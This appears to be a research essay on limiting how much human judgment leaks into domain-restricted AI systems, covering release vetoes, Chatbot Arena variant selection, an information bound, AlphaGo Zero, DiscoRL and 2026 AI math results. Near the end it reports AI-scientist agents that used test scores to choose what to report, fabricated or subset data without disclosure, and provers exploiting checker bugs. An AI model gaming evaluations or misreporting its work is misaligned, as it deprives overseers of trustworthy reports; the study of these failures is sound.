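A second checker would have offered only partial protection. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda, a separate checker, did not have the kernel's bug. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. A system trained against both checkers might eventually find such a combination, so developers should keep at least one checker out of training.

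### Letting people stop a release but not choose its replacement

Developers could keep the benefit of informal inspection by letting people veto a candidate but not choose its replacement. Before testing, developers would set the metrics and decide what happens after a veto, such as keeping the existing version or inspecting the candidate with the next-highest score. Inspectors could then examine the leading candidate however they liked and veto it without having to measure what was wrong, but they could not approve a candidate that had failed the metrics.

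OpenAI's promise to block launches on qualitative grounds resembles the first half of this rule. Its post did not say who could insist on a block, or how the company would choose a replacement. The choice of replacement matters because, as the return to GG shows, an existing version may have the same fault as the new one. Inspectors therefore need to be able to veto the replacement as well. If they rejected both versions, a laboratory with an unreleased theorem prover could release nothing, but that would be much harder for a company with 500 million weekly users.

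A single veto conveys at most one bit, but a series of vetoes can let inspectors choose the outcome. Suppose the metrics rank five candidates and inspectors may veto as many as they like. They can work down the list until they reach one they like, or reject all five, which gives them the same six options as choosing freely. If they have only one veto, and the existing version stays in use after it, there are only two possible outcomes. The rule therefore needs a limit on vetoes, much as stop-only reports on a STEM AI need a cap on attempts. Inspectors should also decide on each candidate before they see the next.

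Developers can learn far more from the reason for a veto than from the veto itself. They may guess the reason from who objected, and they can hardly avoid hearing it once a product is public. After the complaints about HH, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. This was probably worth doing, but it turned an objection into a standard that later models would have to meet. Developers who do the same should record the change in the selection ledger.

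Mathematicians can often safely share their reason for stopping a release, because a program can confirm it. If an inspector suspects that a proof is empty and a separate checker rejects it, the developers learn about a bug rather than about the inspector's taste. They need to know about the bug because the next candidate would otherwise train against the same faulty checker and might well exploit it in the same way. *ProofGate* proposes an automated audit for Lean proofs that looks for banned commands and unapproved assumptions, and searches for counterexamples to the theorem. If the inspector only finds a proof ugly, the developers should learn nothing beyond the fact that the release has stopped.

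It is harder to handle an objection that a formal statement does not mean what its author intended. ProofGate includes a score for how well a statement matches the original problem, but people still have to decide how close the match must be. The developers could send the objection to someone outside the project, who would correct the statement without seeing how any candidate had tried to prove it.

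Commercial pressure can also make a veto hard to enforce. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. An inspector who objects under that pressure is asking colleagues to give up a measurable gain because of a fault nobody has measured. Colleagues are more likely to agree if they made the veto binding before they saw the scores.

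## Chatbot Arena: counting the versions that were tried

OpenAI used its users' preferences to help pick HH from a handful of versions. Companies have used visitors' votes on the public ranking site Chatbot Arena to help choose among dozens. Neither the companies nor the site published a full list of the versions tried, so other researchers had to reconstruct one from outside. The models are general chatbots that learned from human writing, and the votes measure what people like, so the case gives little evidence about what a domain-restricted system would learn. But the arithmetic of picking the best of many candidates is the same for both.

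### How votes become a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a site where a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for the better one, and only then learns which models wrote them. University researchers launched the site in 2023 under the name LMSYS. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability 1/(1 + e^(β_j − β_i)). The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and rescales them so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and 11 points about 52%. The method can compare two models that were never matched against each other, but it assumes that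 each model's votes are a fair sample of its performance.

### Twenty-seven versions from Meta

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The public records left out unreleased models, so the researchers looked for them with a program that entered 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the program should not have affected the rankings. Models with code names such as "kronus" and "polus" answered that they were Llama, trained by Meta.

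The researchers identified 64 private models from ten organisations, and 14 more that they could not trace. Meta had 27 in the period before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for tasks involving images. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena. They disclosed that Cohere's private models in this period were part of their experiments.

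A provider could test many versions in this way and publish the score of only one. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one provider tried 27 versions before making one public, which ranked second. It was also unclear which version had been ranked. Willison quotes a statement from Arena that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed version of Llama 4 Maverick was customised to appeal to human preferences. Arena then added the version that people could download.

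Singh and colleagues called the practice an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the rules had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. LMSYS (2024) did publish rules for testing unreleased models under anonymous labels and sharing the results privately. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every provider to test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

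### How much the best of many gains

If a company submits 27 equally good versions, luck will inflate the highest score, as it did for the 100 candidates tested on secret problems. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. Singh and colleagues calculate that a score's standard error is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes between evenly matched models. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000, so the highest score would be about 22 points too high in the first case and 13 in the second.

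Real versions also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200, and the best of 20 scored about 50 points above that average. (The paper's summary of findings gives about 100 points from ten variants, which conflicts with its main text and appendix.) In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants, while the other developer submitted only one.

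They also ran two live tests. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The first gap is noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If the published margins are the usual 95% intervals, the second gap is roughly twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference between the versions. The size of the gain depends mainly on how much the versions of a typical model differ, and two pairs are too few to show that.

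LMArena estimated the effect of private testing at only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to nothing as new votes arrived. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, gets this figure by simulating identical submissions, starting from real Arena data. In the note, LMArena objects that the original simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* simply drew scores from a bell curve, so the result depended entirely on the width the researchers chose. Singh and colleagues now describe a simulation that generates individual contests and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them, but they still have to assume how much the variants truly differ.

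For identical variants, the two sides nearly agree. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 17.7 points for the best of 50 after 3,000 votes. The formula is an approximation that runs high, and the exact average for normal errors is about 14. The larger disagreement is over whether to count real differences between variants as part of the gain. The following figures apply the same assumptions to 27 variants with 3,000 votes each:

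| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Winner's score above the true average | Part due to real superiority | Part due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

LMArena argues that the real part is no problem, because a benchmark should help people find the best model. That is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but less fair to a company that submitted one version and is ranked against the best of another company's 27. The last row is the most worrying for anyone trying to keep human judgment out of a system, because there the voters' preferences largely decide which version is kept.

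Fresh votes correct only the part of a high score that is due to luck. If a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Pooling 2,000 fresh votes with 3,000 early ones would reduce a 13-point error to about 8 points, while scoring the model on the fresh votes alone would remove it. Either way, the provider still releases the version that the early votes favoured.

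Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets providers test several variants and receive the results privately, and marks the winner's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. Publishing every score would be more useful than publishing the number of variants. If 27 published scores had a standard deviation of 21 points, and noise alone would produce one of 6.3, readers could work out that the true standard deviation was about 20 and that most of the winner's lead was real.

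### Counting the information in a choice

A choice of one version out of *N* can convey at most log₂ *N* bits, however many votes are used to make it. For 27 versions this is about 4.8 bits, slightly less than the answers to five yes-or-no questions. Ten such rounds, each starting from the previous winner, could convey up to about 48 bits.

The same reasoning gives a limit for any process of selection, using four quantities:

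- *D* is the initial design, meaning the code, the training problems and everything else that developers settle before they see a result.
- *J* is the human judgment in question, such as the preferences of voters or reviewers.
- *T* is the transcript, a record of all the results and choices that affect what the developers do next.
- *M* is the finished model.

The entropy H(T|D) is the average number of bits needed to write down the transcript for someone who already knows the design. The mutual information I(J;M|D) is the average number of bits that someone who knows the design could learn about the judgment by examining the model. This is the leakage. Suppose that, once the design is fixed, judgment can affect the model only through the transcript. The limit then follows in three steps:

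1. The model cannot hold more information about the judgment than the transcript does, because processing a message cannot add information about its source. So I(J;M|D) ≤ I(J;T|D).
2. The information that the transcript carries about the judgment is its entropy minus whatever would remain uncertain to someone who knew the judgment. So I(J;T|D) = H(T|D) − H(T|J,D).
3. That remaining uncertainty cannot be negative. So I(J;M|D) ≤ H(T|D).

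The entropy, in turn, is at most the logarithm of the number of possible transcripts, so 27 options give at most 4.8 bits. For FrontierMath, counting possible records also gave an upper limit on how far developers could overfit a holdout.

The second step shows that a misleading score and leakage are separate problems, so an accurate final score is not evidence that little human judgment got through. If the 27 versions are identical, the winner is random. Knowing the voters' preferences would not help predict it, so the leakage is zero even though the winner's score is 13 points too high. If the versions differ widely and there are many votes, the score is almost exactly right, but the preferences nearly determine the winner and the leakage could approach 4.8 bits.

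The limit also rises quickly when developers act on more than the name of the winner:

| What the developers act on | Most information it can convey |
|---|---|
| Which of 27 versions scored highest | 4.8 bits |
| The order of all 27 | 93 bits |
| All 27 scores, to the nearest point within a 400-point range | 233 bits |
| 600 individual votes, each a win or a loss | 600 bits |

LMSYS's 2024 rules offered providers up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model, or 600 votes out of 3,000. The text of the conversations would add far more information. Companies that run a model on their own computers also receive every question that visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues found that testing three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts collected from 5.9% to 19.4%.

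This text can be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test did not improve. LMArena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions judged by a language model, so the result does not show what would happen on Arena itself. The result does suggest that a developer can learn a good deal about a particular kind of test from the conversations, and a count of the versions tried would not include what was learned this way.

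### What the bound leaves out

The derivation assumes that the transcript is complete. If a researcher changes a setting because of an unrecorded impression, as in the example of the ugly transit map, the inequality no longer applies. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, describe how easily this happens in applied research. Many analysts seem to try several ways of preparing their data, such as different methods for filling in missing values, and keep whichever works best, often without realising that they are tuning the model. They leave the attempts out of their reports, which makes the model's performance look better than it is. The developers of a physics model could do the same by removing training problems that seem badly posed after the model fails on them.

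The bound also takes the initial design as given, so a design that included a million human conversations would add nothing to the count. A team could even reset its count to zero by declaring a heavily revised system the starting point of a new project. To prevent this, the ledger would need to include the history of any earlier system the design was based on.

Free-form changes to code can carry many bits of information. A new function of 4,000 characters might carry 4,000 bits even at one bit per character. Developers could estimate an upper limit by compressing each change with a program chosen in advance and counting the bits that remain. This limit would be valid but too loose to be reassuring, because most of those bits would concern programming rather than anyone's preferences. The limit is much tighter when developers choose from a short, fixed menu of changes.

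A low total is not necessarily safe either. Choosing one of 27 candidates conveys far too little information to write a description of the voters into a network. But if one candidate has already formed a human model from clues in its training problems, and that model helps it score well, the choice can bring the whole model into the finished system. The bound still holds, because the candidate learned about people from the design and the voters only selected it.

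In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) developed a quick way to find the votes that most affect a ranking, and found that removing a very small fraction of Arena's votes can change the order at the top. A developer who always releases the top-ranked version could therefore release a different model because of a few visitors' opinions.

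### Hiding information from a capable system

Counting bits is most reassuring if a system that receives little information about people stays ignorant of them. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that it would. He was considering systems trained to answer questions, which might learn to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. One way to prevent this would be to keep them from learning what people are like.

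Christiano thought some leakage was inevitable, because anything people make reveals something about how they think. Training on questions and answers might also give a system enough information to work out how people describe the world. This second objection is weaker for a theorem prover that learns only from a proof checker, since nobody gives it human answers to imitate, but the first still applies because people choose the theorems and definitions.

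Christiano's broader worry was "security through obscurity", protection that lasts only as long as an opponent fails to discover certain facts. A more capable system can infer more from the same clues, so a design that keeps a weak system ignorant may not work for a strong one. The bound does not address this worry, because it limits what arrives after the design, not what a system can deduce from the design itself. Christiano preferred methods that would still work if the AI understood people and its own training well. But Christiano accepted that hiding information would overcome the specific difficulties raised in two earlier posts, and might have returned to the idea if other approaches had failed.

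Testing a finished model for knowledge of people, instead of relying on a count, is hard, according to a comment under Christiano's post. Some methods train a model to conceal a fact from an adversary, a second program that tries to read the fact from the model's internal activity. This works if the fact varies and the adversary does not already have it. But developers cannot rerun the whole training process in many worlds where people are different. They could train the adversary to answer questions about people, but it might learn the answers itself and reveal nothing about the model. If it had too little time or computing power to learn them, the model's knowledge might be hidden well enough to escape detection.

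The bound avoids this problem because the number of possible transcripts does not depend on what people might have been like. Developers could also run a more modest experiment, in which they recruit two panels of reviewers with different tastes, randomly assign one panel to each of several small training projects, and ask an outsider to guess from each finished model which panel reviewed it. If the guesses were better than chance, some of the panels' tastes must have reached the models. The experiment could not detect preferences that both panels shared, such as a liking for short proofs, and those are the preferences a system could most usefully exploit in other people.

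### How complete a ledger can be

Developers barely notice some of the choices that belong in a selection ledger. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) proposes an unusually broad count that covers all of a system's hyperparameters, the settings that are fixed before the system starts a task and affect how it behaves. Kriuk aims to measure how far a learning system can configure itself, and the book reports no experiments, but the proposed list is close to what a ledger would need.

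Each setting receives a value from 0, if a person chose it, to 1, if the system works it out from the task. The system's index is a weighted average of these values. If people chose eight of ten equally important settings and the system worked out the other two entirely by itself, its index would be 0.2. An unchanged default counts as 0 because somebody originally chose it. Kriuk estimates that a typical applied project involves at least 50 such choices and sometimes several hundred. They include the measure of error that training tries to reduce, the rule for choosing among saved versions, and the design of the evaluation.

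Counting defaults is sensible, because researchers found good ones through years of trial and error on problems people cared about. Even AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, depended on settings that people had chosen. But for measuring leakage, it matters when people made a choice and what they had seen. Kriuk's index gives a value of 0 both to a default that stays in place throughout a project and to a setting that developers change after a bad result, although the first belongs to the initial design and the second to the transcript.

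Suppose a system has 200 settings with four options each, and its developers change 15 of them after seeing results. The new values carry at most 24 bits. The choice of which 15 to change can carry another 74 bits, because there are so many ways to pick 15 settings out of 200. A ledger therefore needs to include the settings developers could have changed but left alone.

Kriuk acknowledges that the index depends on which settings appear in the list, so anyone who reports it should also publish the list. People could improve their result by hard-coding a choice and no longer counting it. Kriuk also points out that engineers often retrain and adjust a system after its release, and that this work rarely appears in its documentation. A ledger that closed on the day of release would also omit this work.

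Software can record every training run, evaluation request and code change, and can refuse to run a test that has no ledger entry, but it cannot record a conversation over lunch or an idea that a researcher abandoned before trying it. A ledger with missing entries gives only a minimum for the amount of selection, and the bound requires a maximum. Firewalls and inspection limits help with this. If developers can see results only through a system that logs each request, they have far fewer ways to act on something the ledger missed.

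How complete a record of versions is also depends on who keeps it. Arena gives every anonymous model its own label, so it could publish how many versions each company submitted, but it cannot see the versions that a company tests and rejects internally. In a laboratory, evaluators could similarly record every result they release, while developers record every change they make. An auditor could then compare the two records and ask about any change that has no result or stated reason behind it.

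## AlphaGo Zero and DiscoRL: automating the choices researchers make

Researchers could shorten their selection ledger by having a program make some of the choices in it. Programs can already tune settings, choose which of two networks to keep, and search for new learning methods, all without forming impressions of the results. The best evidence comes from game-playing AI, where the score determines which candidate is better. People still decide what the program searches and what counts as success.

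### What people chose for AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) reached superhuman strength at Go without learning from any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses both to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's move and the game's winner, which makes the next search stronger. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

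Nobody intervened during training, but people had already made many of the decisions:

| Choice | Value | Who or what made it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and scoring | Go, with a scoring method that a computer can always apply | People |
| Network | 20 layered blocks in the first run, 40 in the second | People |
| Search effort | 1,600 simulations per move | People |
| Other search settings | Whatever won most games | Automated tuning |
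| Promotion | A new network must win more than 55% of 400 games | People wrote the rule and a program applied it |
| When to resign a game | At most 5% of resigned games should have been winnable | A program, within a limit people set |
| Length of training | About 3 days, then about 40 | People |

The promotion rule is a preregistered automated metric. After every 1,000 training steps, a program played the newest network against the best one so far, and the winner generated the next training games. A network no stronger than its rival would pass by luck only about 2% of the time. The program made about 700 of these decisions in the first run and 3,100 in the second, based only on which network won. If people had made these thousands of decisions by judging the style of play, much of their taste could have reached the network.

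Human judgment had more influence on the network's design. Silver and colleagues borrowed the design from image recognition, where researchers had already learned what worked, and chose the training settings to match. When they compared designs on the same data, the borrowed one added over 600 points to AlphaGo's Elo rating, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. (A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.) These choices greatly improved the system's play but probably gave it very little information about people.

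AlphaGo Zero could nevertheless predict some of the moves human professionals make. A network trained on human games predicted them better, although AlphaGo Zero was beating that network within a day of training. In that sense AlphaGo Zero had a weak model of humans, which probably worked mainly where professionals and the program found the same good move. A system trained without human data can still learn something about people if they have worked on the same problems.

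### Tuning settings by machine

DeepMind had used automated tuning on the earlier AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games and so was not domain-restricted. *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team first tried testing one setting at a time. Testing each value took 1,000 games and nearly seven hours on 400 graphics processors, so trying five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days.

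They switched to Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to decide what to test next:

1. A program plays 50 games between AlphaGo with some new combination of settings and a fixed version of AlphaGo.
2. It updates a statistical model that estimates the win rate for every other combination, and how uncertain each estimate is.
3. It next tries the combination with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the result would beat a target, counting any shortfall as zero.
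4. After repeating this up to a few hundred times, it recommends the combination with the highest estimated win rate.

Expected improvement favours combinations that might turn out very well. Suppose the target is a 56% win rate. A combination that is certain to win 55% of games has an expected improvement of zero. One that is equally likely to win 45% or 65% also averages 55%, but its expected improvement is 4.5 percentage points, so the program tries it.

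In each of two rounds of design before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning the search settings raised AlphaGo's win rate against its untuned self from 50%, to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other. With a tuned formula for dividing its time between moves, AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move. (The paper's abstract gives 66.5% as the win rate after tuning the agent before the match, without mentioning the time formula.) The best settings were very different from the ones people had found by hand, and in some cases people could not have reached them by changing one or two settings at a time.

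Chen and colleagues still chose which settings to tune, usually between three and ten, and wrote the formulas that contained them. AlphaGo judged positions partly with a network and partly by playing out quick simulated games, and the tuning put more and more weight on the network. In response, the team eventually dropped the simulated games, and AlphaGo Zero did without them. A selection ledger would have to include that decision because people made it, even though a program made every measurement behind it.

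Developers can also reuse settings from an earlier project, which saves them from making new choices but brings the old ones into the new system. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, reports that AlphaGo Zero's settings were reused in AlphaZero, the successor that also mastered chess.

### Searching for a learning rule

DiscoRL automates a larger part of the design, the rule by which an agent learns from experience. In their *Nature* paper on DiscoRL, Oh et al. (2025) note that people usually devise such rules through long trial and error. In DQN, a well-known human-designed rule, a network estimates the future reward from each possible action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward the agent received plus the estimated value of the next state.

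DiscoRL replaces this formula with a second neural network, the meta-network. It reads an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for the agent to move towards. Some of these predictions have no preassigned meaning, so the search can determine how they are used.

The meta-network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. Many agents play different games while learning by the same rule. The system measures how well they do, calculates which small changes to the meta-network would have improved their performance, and makes those changes. After many repetitions, the researchers freeze the rule and use it to train new agents.

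Oh and colleagues ran the search on 57 Atari games and tested the resulting rule, Disco57, on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training games and found a second rule, Disco103. Because the second search had used ProcGen and DMLab-30, they tested both rules on three new games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing rules on several demanding benchmarks, and that it improved as they increased the number and variety of training games.

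A small outside test had more mixed results. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) trained agents on six human-designed games with Disco103 and with DQN. DQN had the higher average score on four games, including LunarLander (188 against 94), and Disco103 had the higher average on the other two, including Qbert (874 against 409). These agents were small, read lists of numbers instead of images, and trained for only 4 million steps, compared with 20 to 200 million for agents in DiscoRL's search. The test therefore provides little evidence of how Disco103 performs at full scale, but it suggests that a discovered rule may work best under the conditions people chose for the search.

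People no longer wrote the learning rule, but they still chose the 103 games, the game score as the objective, how long each agent would train, and the general form of the meta-network. Designers made the games for people to play, so a rule that does well on them may depend on the designers' habits, such as rewarding progress often enough to keep a player interested.

### Letting a program make the games

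Gaspard tried to remove that influence by running DiscoRL's search on program-generated games. Each game is a set of random neural networks. One network determines how the position, a list of 32 numbers, changes when the player picks one of four actions. Half the reward depends on whether the player follows a randomly generated strategy, and the other half comes from a network that scores the resulting position. Each game lasts 128 steps.

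Many random games are useless for learning, so Gaspard screened them with a program that trained two agents on each game using a variant of DQN. The program kept a game only if both agents reliably beat the best fixed action and the best repeating pattern of actions. Gaspard then chose 16 of the first 48 games that passed, mostly by rules based on how agents had performed and partly at random.

The learning rule this search produced beat an untrained rule on all 26 games in the study, including the six designed by people. DQN did better than the learned rule on 25 of the 26. Gaspard ran the search only once, with less than 1% of the steps used to find Disco57, and could not tell whether the rule needed more training or more varied games.

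No game designer's taste directly affected the 16 training games, but Gaspard still decided what kind of networks to generate and how to combine the rewards. The screen also kept games on which a human-designed rule did well, so it may have favoured problems that suit such rules. Gaspard could automate the screen too, but would then have to decide what makes one screen better than another.

Moving human choices up a level can still reduce leakage, because people then make fewer choices and can make most of them before seeing any results. If developers choose among ten families of games after each complete search, each choice conveys at most 3.3 bits by the information bound. Changing individual settings throughout development could easily convey hundreds of bits. This advantage disappears if developers keep rewriting the generator until they like the systems it produces.

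### AI agents as developers

Another way to automate development is to have a language model propose the changes. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other automated searches for learning rules, because very little work had examined which methods do best. A language model can rewrite any part of a design, so developers don't have to express the possible changes as a list of settings. But the model learned from human writing, so human judgment influences every change it proposes.

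The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano noticed a small sign of this while working with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an automatic test scores them. He told Quanta Magazine, in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that the system worked better when the team encouraged it with phrases like "You can do this", though nobody knew why. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems and matched it on 36. Encouragement would make no difference to Bayesian optimisation. AlphaEvolve's automatic test limits which programs are kept, but the language model's tendencies still influence which programs are tested.

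If such an agent developed the transit system, it could prefer designs that resemble what the texts it had read describe as good transit planning. The system might then reflect the preferences of human reviewers even if no human had reviewed it. Copies of the same agent would also tend to share blind spots, so a check by a second copy would not be independent.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested whether two open-source "AI scientists", Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, follow the rules of good research. Both systems plan experiments, run them and write papers. The researchers invented a task in which a program has to work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so the systems' language models could not have seen the answers in training.

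To test for data leakage, they mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples. A method that did not use the test data could therefore score only about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had used it. Neither system did. But in two of 20 runs Agent Laboratory used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not disclose this. The AI Scientist v2 did something similar in five of 20 runs, sometimes without disclosing it, and reported 100% accuracy in three of them.

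To test for selective reporting, the researchers used sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst by their results on the training and validation data. They reversed the test scores, so that the top-ranked experiment had the worst test score, and ran each system's selection program again.

| | Chose the best experiment, original scores | Chose the best, reversed test scores | Chose the worst, original scores | Chose the worst, reversed test scores |
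|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Both systems used test scores to decide what to report. Current agents use much stronger models, so these rates may be out of date. But both designs let the selection program see the test results, and a stronger model with the same access would have the same opportunity, which an evaluation firewall would remove.

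Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems picked the measures that made their results look better, but small details of the instructions affected their choices. When Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list 82% of the time. The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 18% of the time, but 47% of the time when the researchers showed it the best previous scores. Whoever writes the list or decides what information to show with it may, in effect, be making the agent's choice. Developers could shuffle the options and leave out earlier scores, but they would have to anticipate each influence of this kind.

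One advantage AI developers have over people is that software can log everything they read and write. Luo and colleagues asked another language model to check the AI scientists' projects for faults, which half of them contained. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished papers, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten were faulty, about three-quarters of its warnings would be mistaken, so a person or a better program would need to check them.

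### What a useful system has to know about people

Automation does not resolve the objection that restricted systems may be too weak to be worth building. Rohin Shah (not the Shah of the AI-scientist study) made this argument in 2019 in response to Kumar and Garrabrant. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Developers can supply some of this information, such as a preference for plans with few side effects. But Shah thought the most useful systems would be the ones that could obtain and correctly interpret the most information about what people want. Such a system would understand people well, and would therefore have a human model.

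Shah accepted the risks that Kumar and Garrabrant described, but thought developers could give up the most useful systems only with very strong global coordination, or if one developer were so far ahead that it could hold back without losing its lead.

Hubinger's 2020 description of STEM AI was not a reply to Shah, but it contains an answer, which is that solving technical problems alone could be valuable enough. Hubinger suggested that using STEM AI to solve problems like protein folding or nanotechnology could bring greater economic benefits than any other form of advanced AI, and could help cure major diseases. A developer might also gain a large enough lead to invest heavily in making other kinds of AI safe.

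Hubinger also saw a serious drawback in STEM AI, which could not help researchers align later systems because it would be safe only as long as it did not think about people. It could therefore speed up the development of advanced AI without making that AI any safer. Developers might reduce this problem by directing STEM AI towards something like whole-brain emulation (simulating a human brain), but Hubinger was unsure whether that would work.

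Shah's argument is weakest where people can write down exactly what they want. A theorem's formal statement specifies what a prover has to prove, and a proof checker can verify the result. The prover needs no information about anyone's preferences to find a proof, though it would need some to choose an interesting theorem or write a clear explanation. Shah allowed that systems with formal specifications might be an exception, but expected them to be of limited use.

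### The general-purpose models of 2026

General-purpose language models produced the main mathematical results of 2026, even though mathematics is where restricted AI should be best able to compete. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI states that the model was built for general-purpose reasoning and not trained specifically for mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a large language model trained for general reasoning.

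In August, an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, improved a longstanding result about the Riemann zeta function. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) explains that a staff member had asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about where this function equals zero. Claude failed to prove it but found the improvement along the way.

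In September, OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company used about 10,000 AI agents and spent "millions of dollars". According to OpenAI, staff gave the agents the solution to a related problem about the Euler equations, encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, and used its Codex software to combine the most useful insights. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The agents therefore built on recent work and one another's ideas, with people steering them.

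The Riemann hypothesis itself was proved in November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the 17 million lines of Lean code with several proof checkers. In his announcement, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he guided Claude towards a promising combination of ideas before Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof extends an older method developed by the mathematician Stepanov.

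Specialised provers also rely on language models. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) summarises a system that solved nine open Erdős problems by having language models suggest strategies and Lean check each step. For an earlier DeepMind prover, researchers trained a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to translate ordinary mathematical statements into Lean. *DeepMind's latest* quotes one of them, Hubert, as saying that this was needed because very little mathematics existed in formal languages. No domain-restricted system appears to have produced a research result comparable to any of these.

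This is strong evidence that restriction is now a competitive disadvantage, though not for the reason Shah gave. The Riemann hypothesis is a precise statement, so developers could have specified exactly what they wanted from a restricted prover. But the prover would have lacked the enormous written record of how mathematicians solve problems. Human text contains methods as well as preferences, and developers cannot easily collect one without the other.

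Funding probably explains part of the gap. Companies can sell a general-purpose model to almost anyone, so they can afford to spend far more on it than on a theorem prover. A fair comparison would train two systems with the same computing power, one on mathematics alone and the other on both mathematics and general text. Nobody appears to have done this at near the scale of the leading models.

AlphaGo Zero shows that human data is not always an advantage. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had the same basic design but had also learned from human games. But Go provides an endless series of suitable opponents, because each network can play a copy of itself. A proof checker can verify a proof, but it can't identify which theorem would be worth trying next. If researchers could generate a similarly useful series of theorems, a restricted prover might catch up.

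Hubinger's point about the value of technical work still holds, but general-purpose models can now do much of that work too. A company that wants a proof has little commercial reason to pay for a weaker, restricted prover. The leading companies also don't seem ready to hold back, which Shah thought they would have to do. Axios reports that OpenAI began its September effort after its researchers heard rumours that two other famous problems had been solved.

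Formal proof also makes it easier to use a general-purpose model for mathematics. Separate programs checked Claude's Riemann proof, so nobody needs to trust Claude's opinion of it or find it persuasive. This gives people much of the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, without restricting the model. But the audit covers only the proof, and the model still understands people well enough to mislead them about other things.

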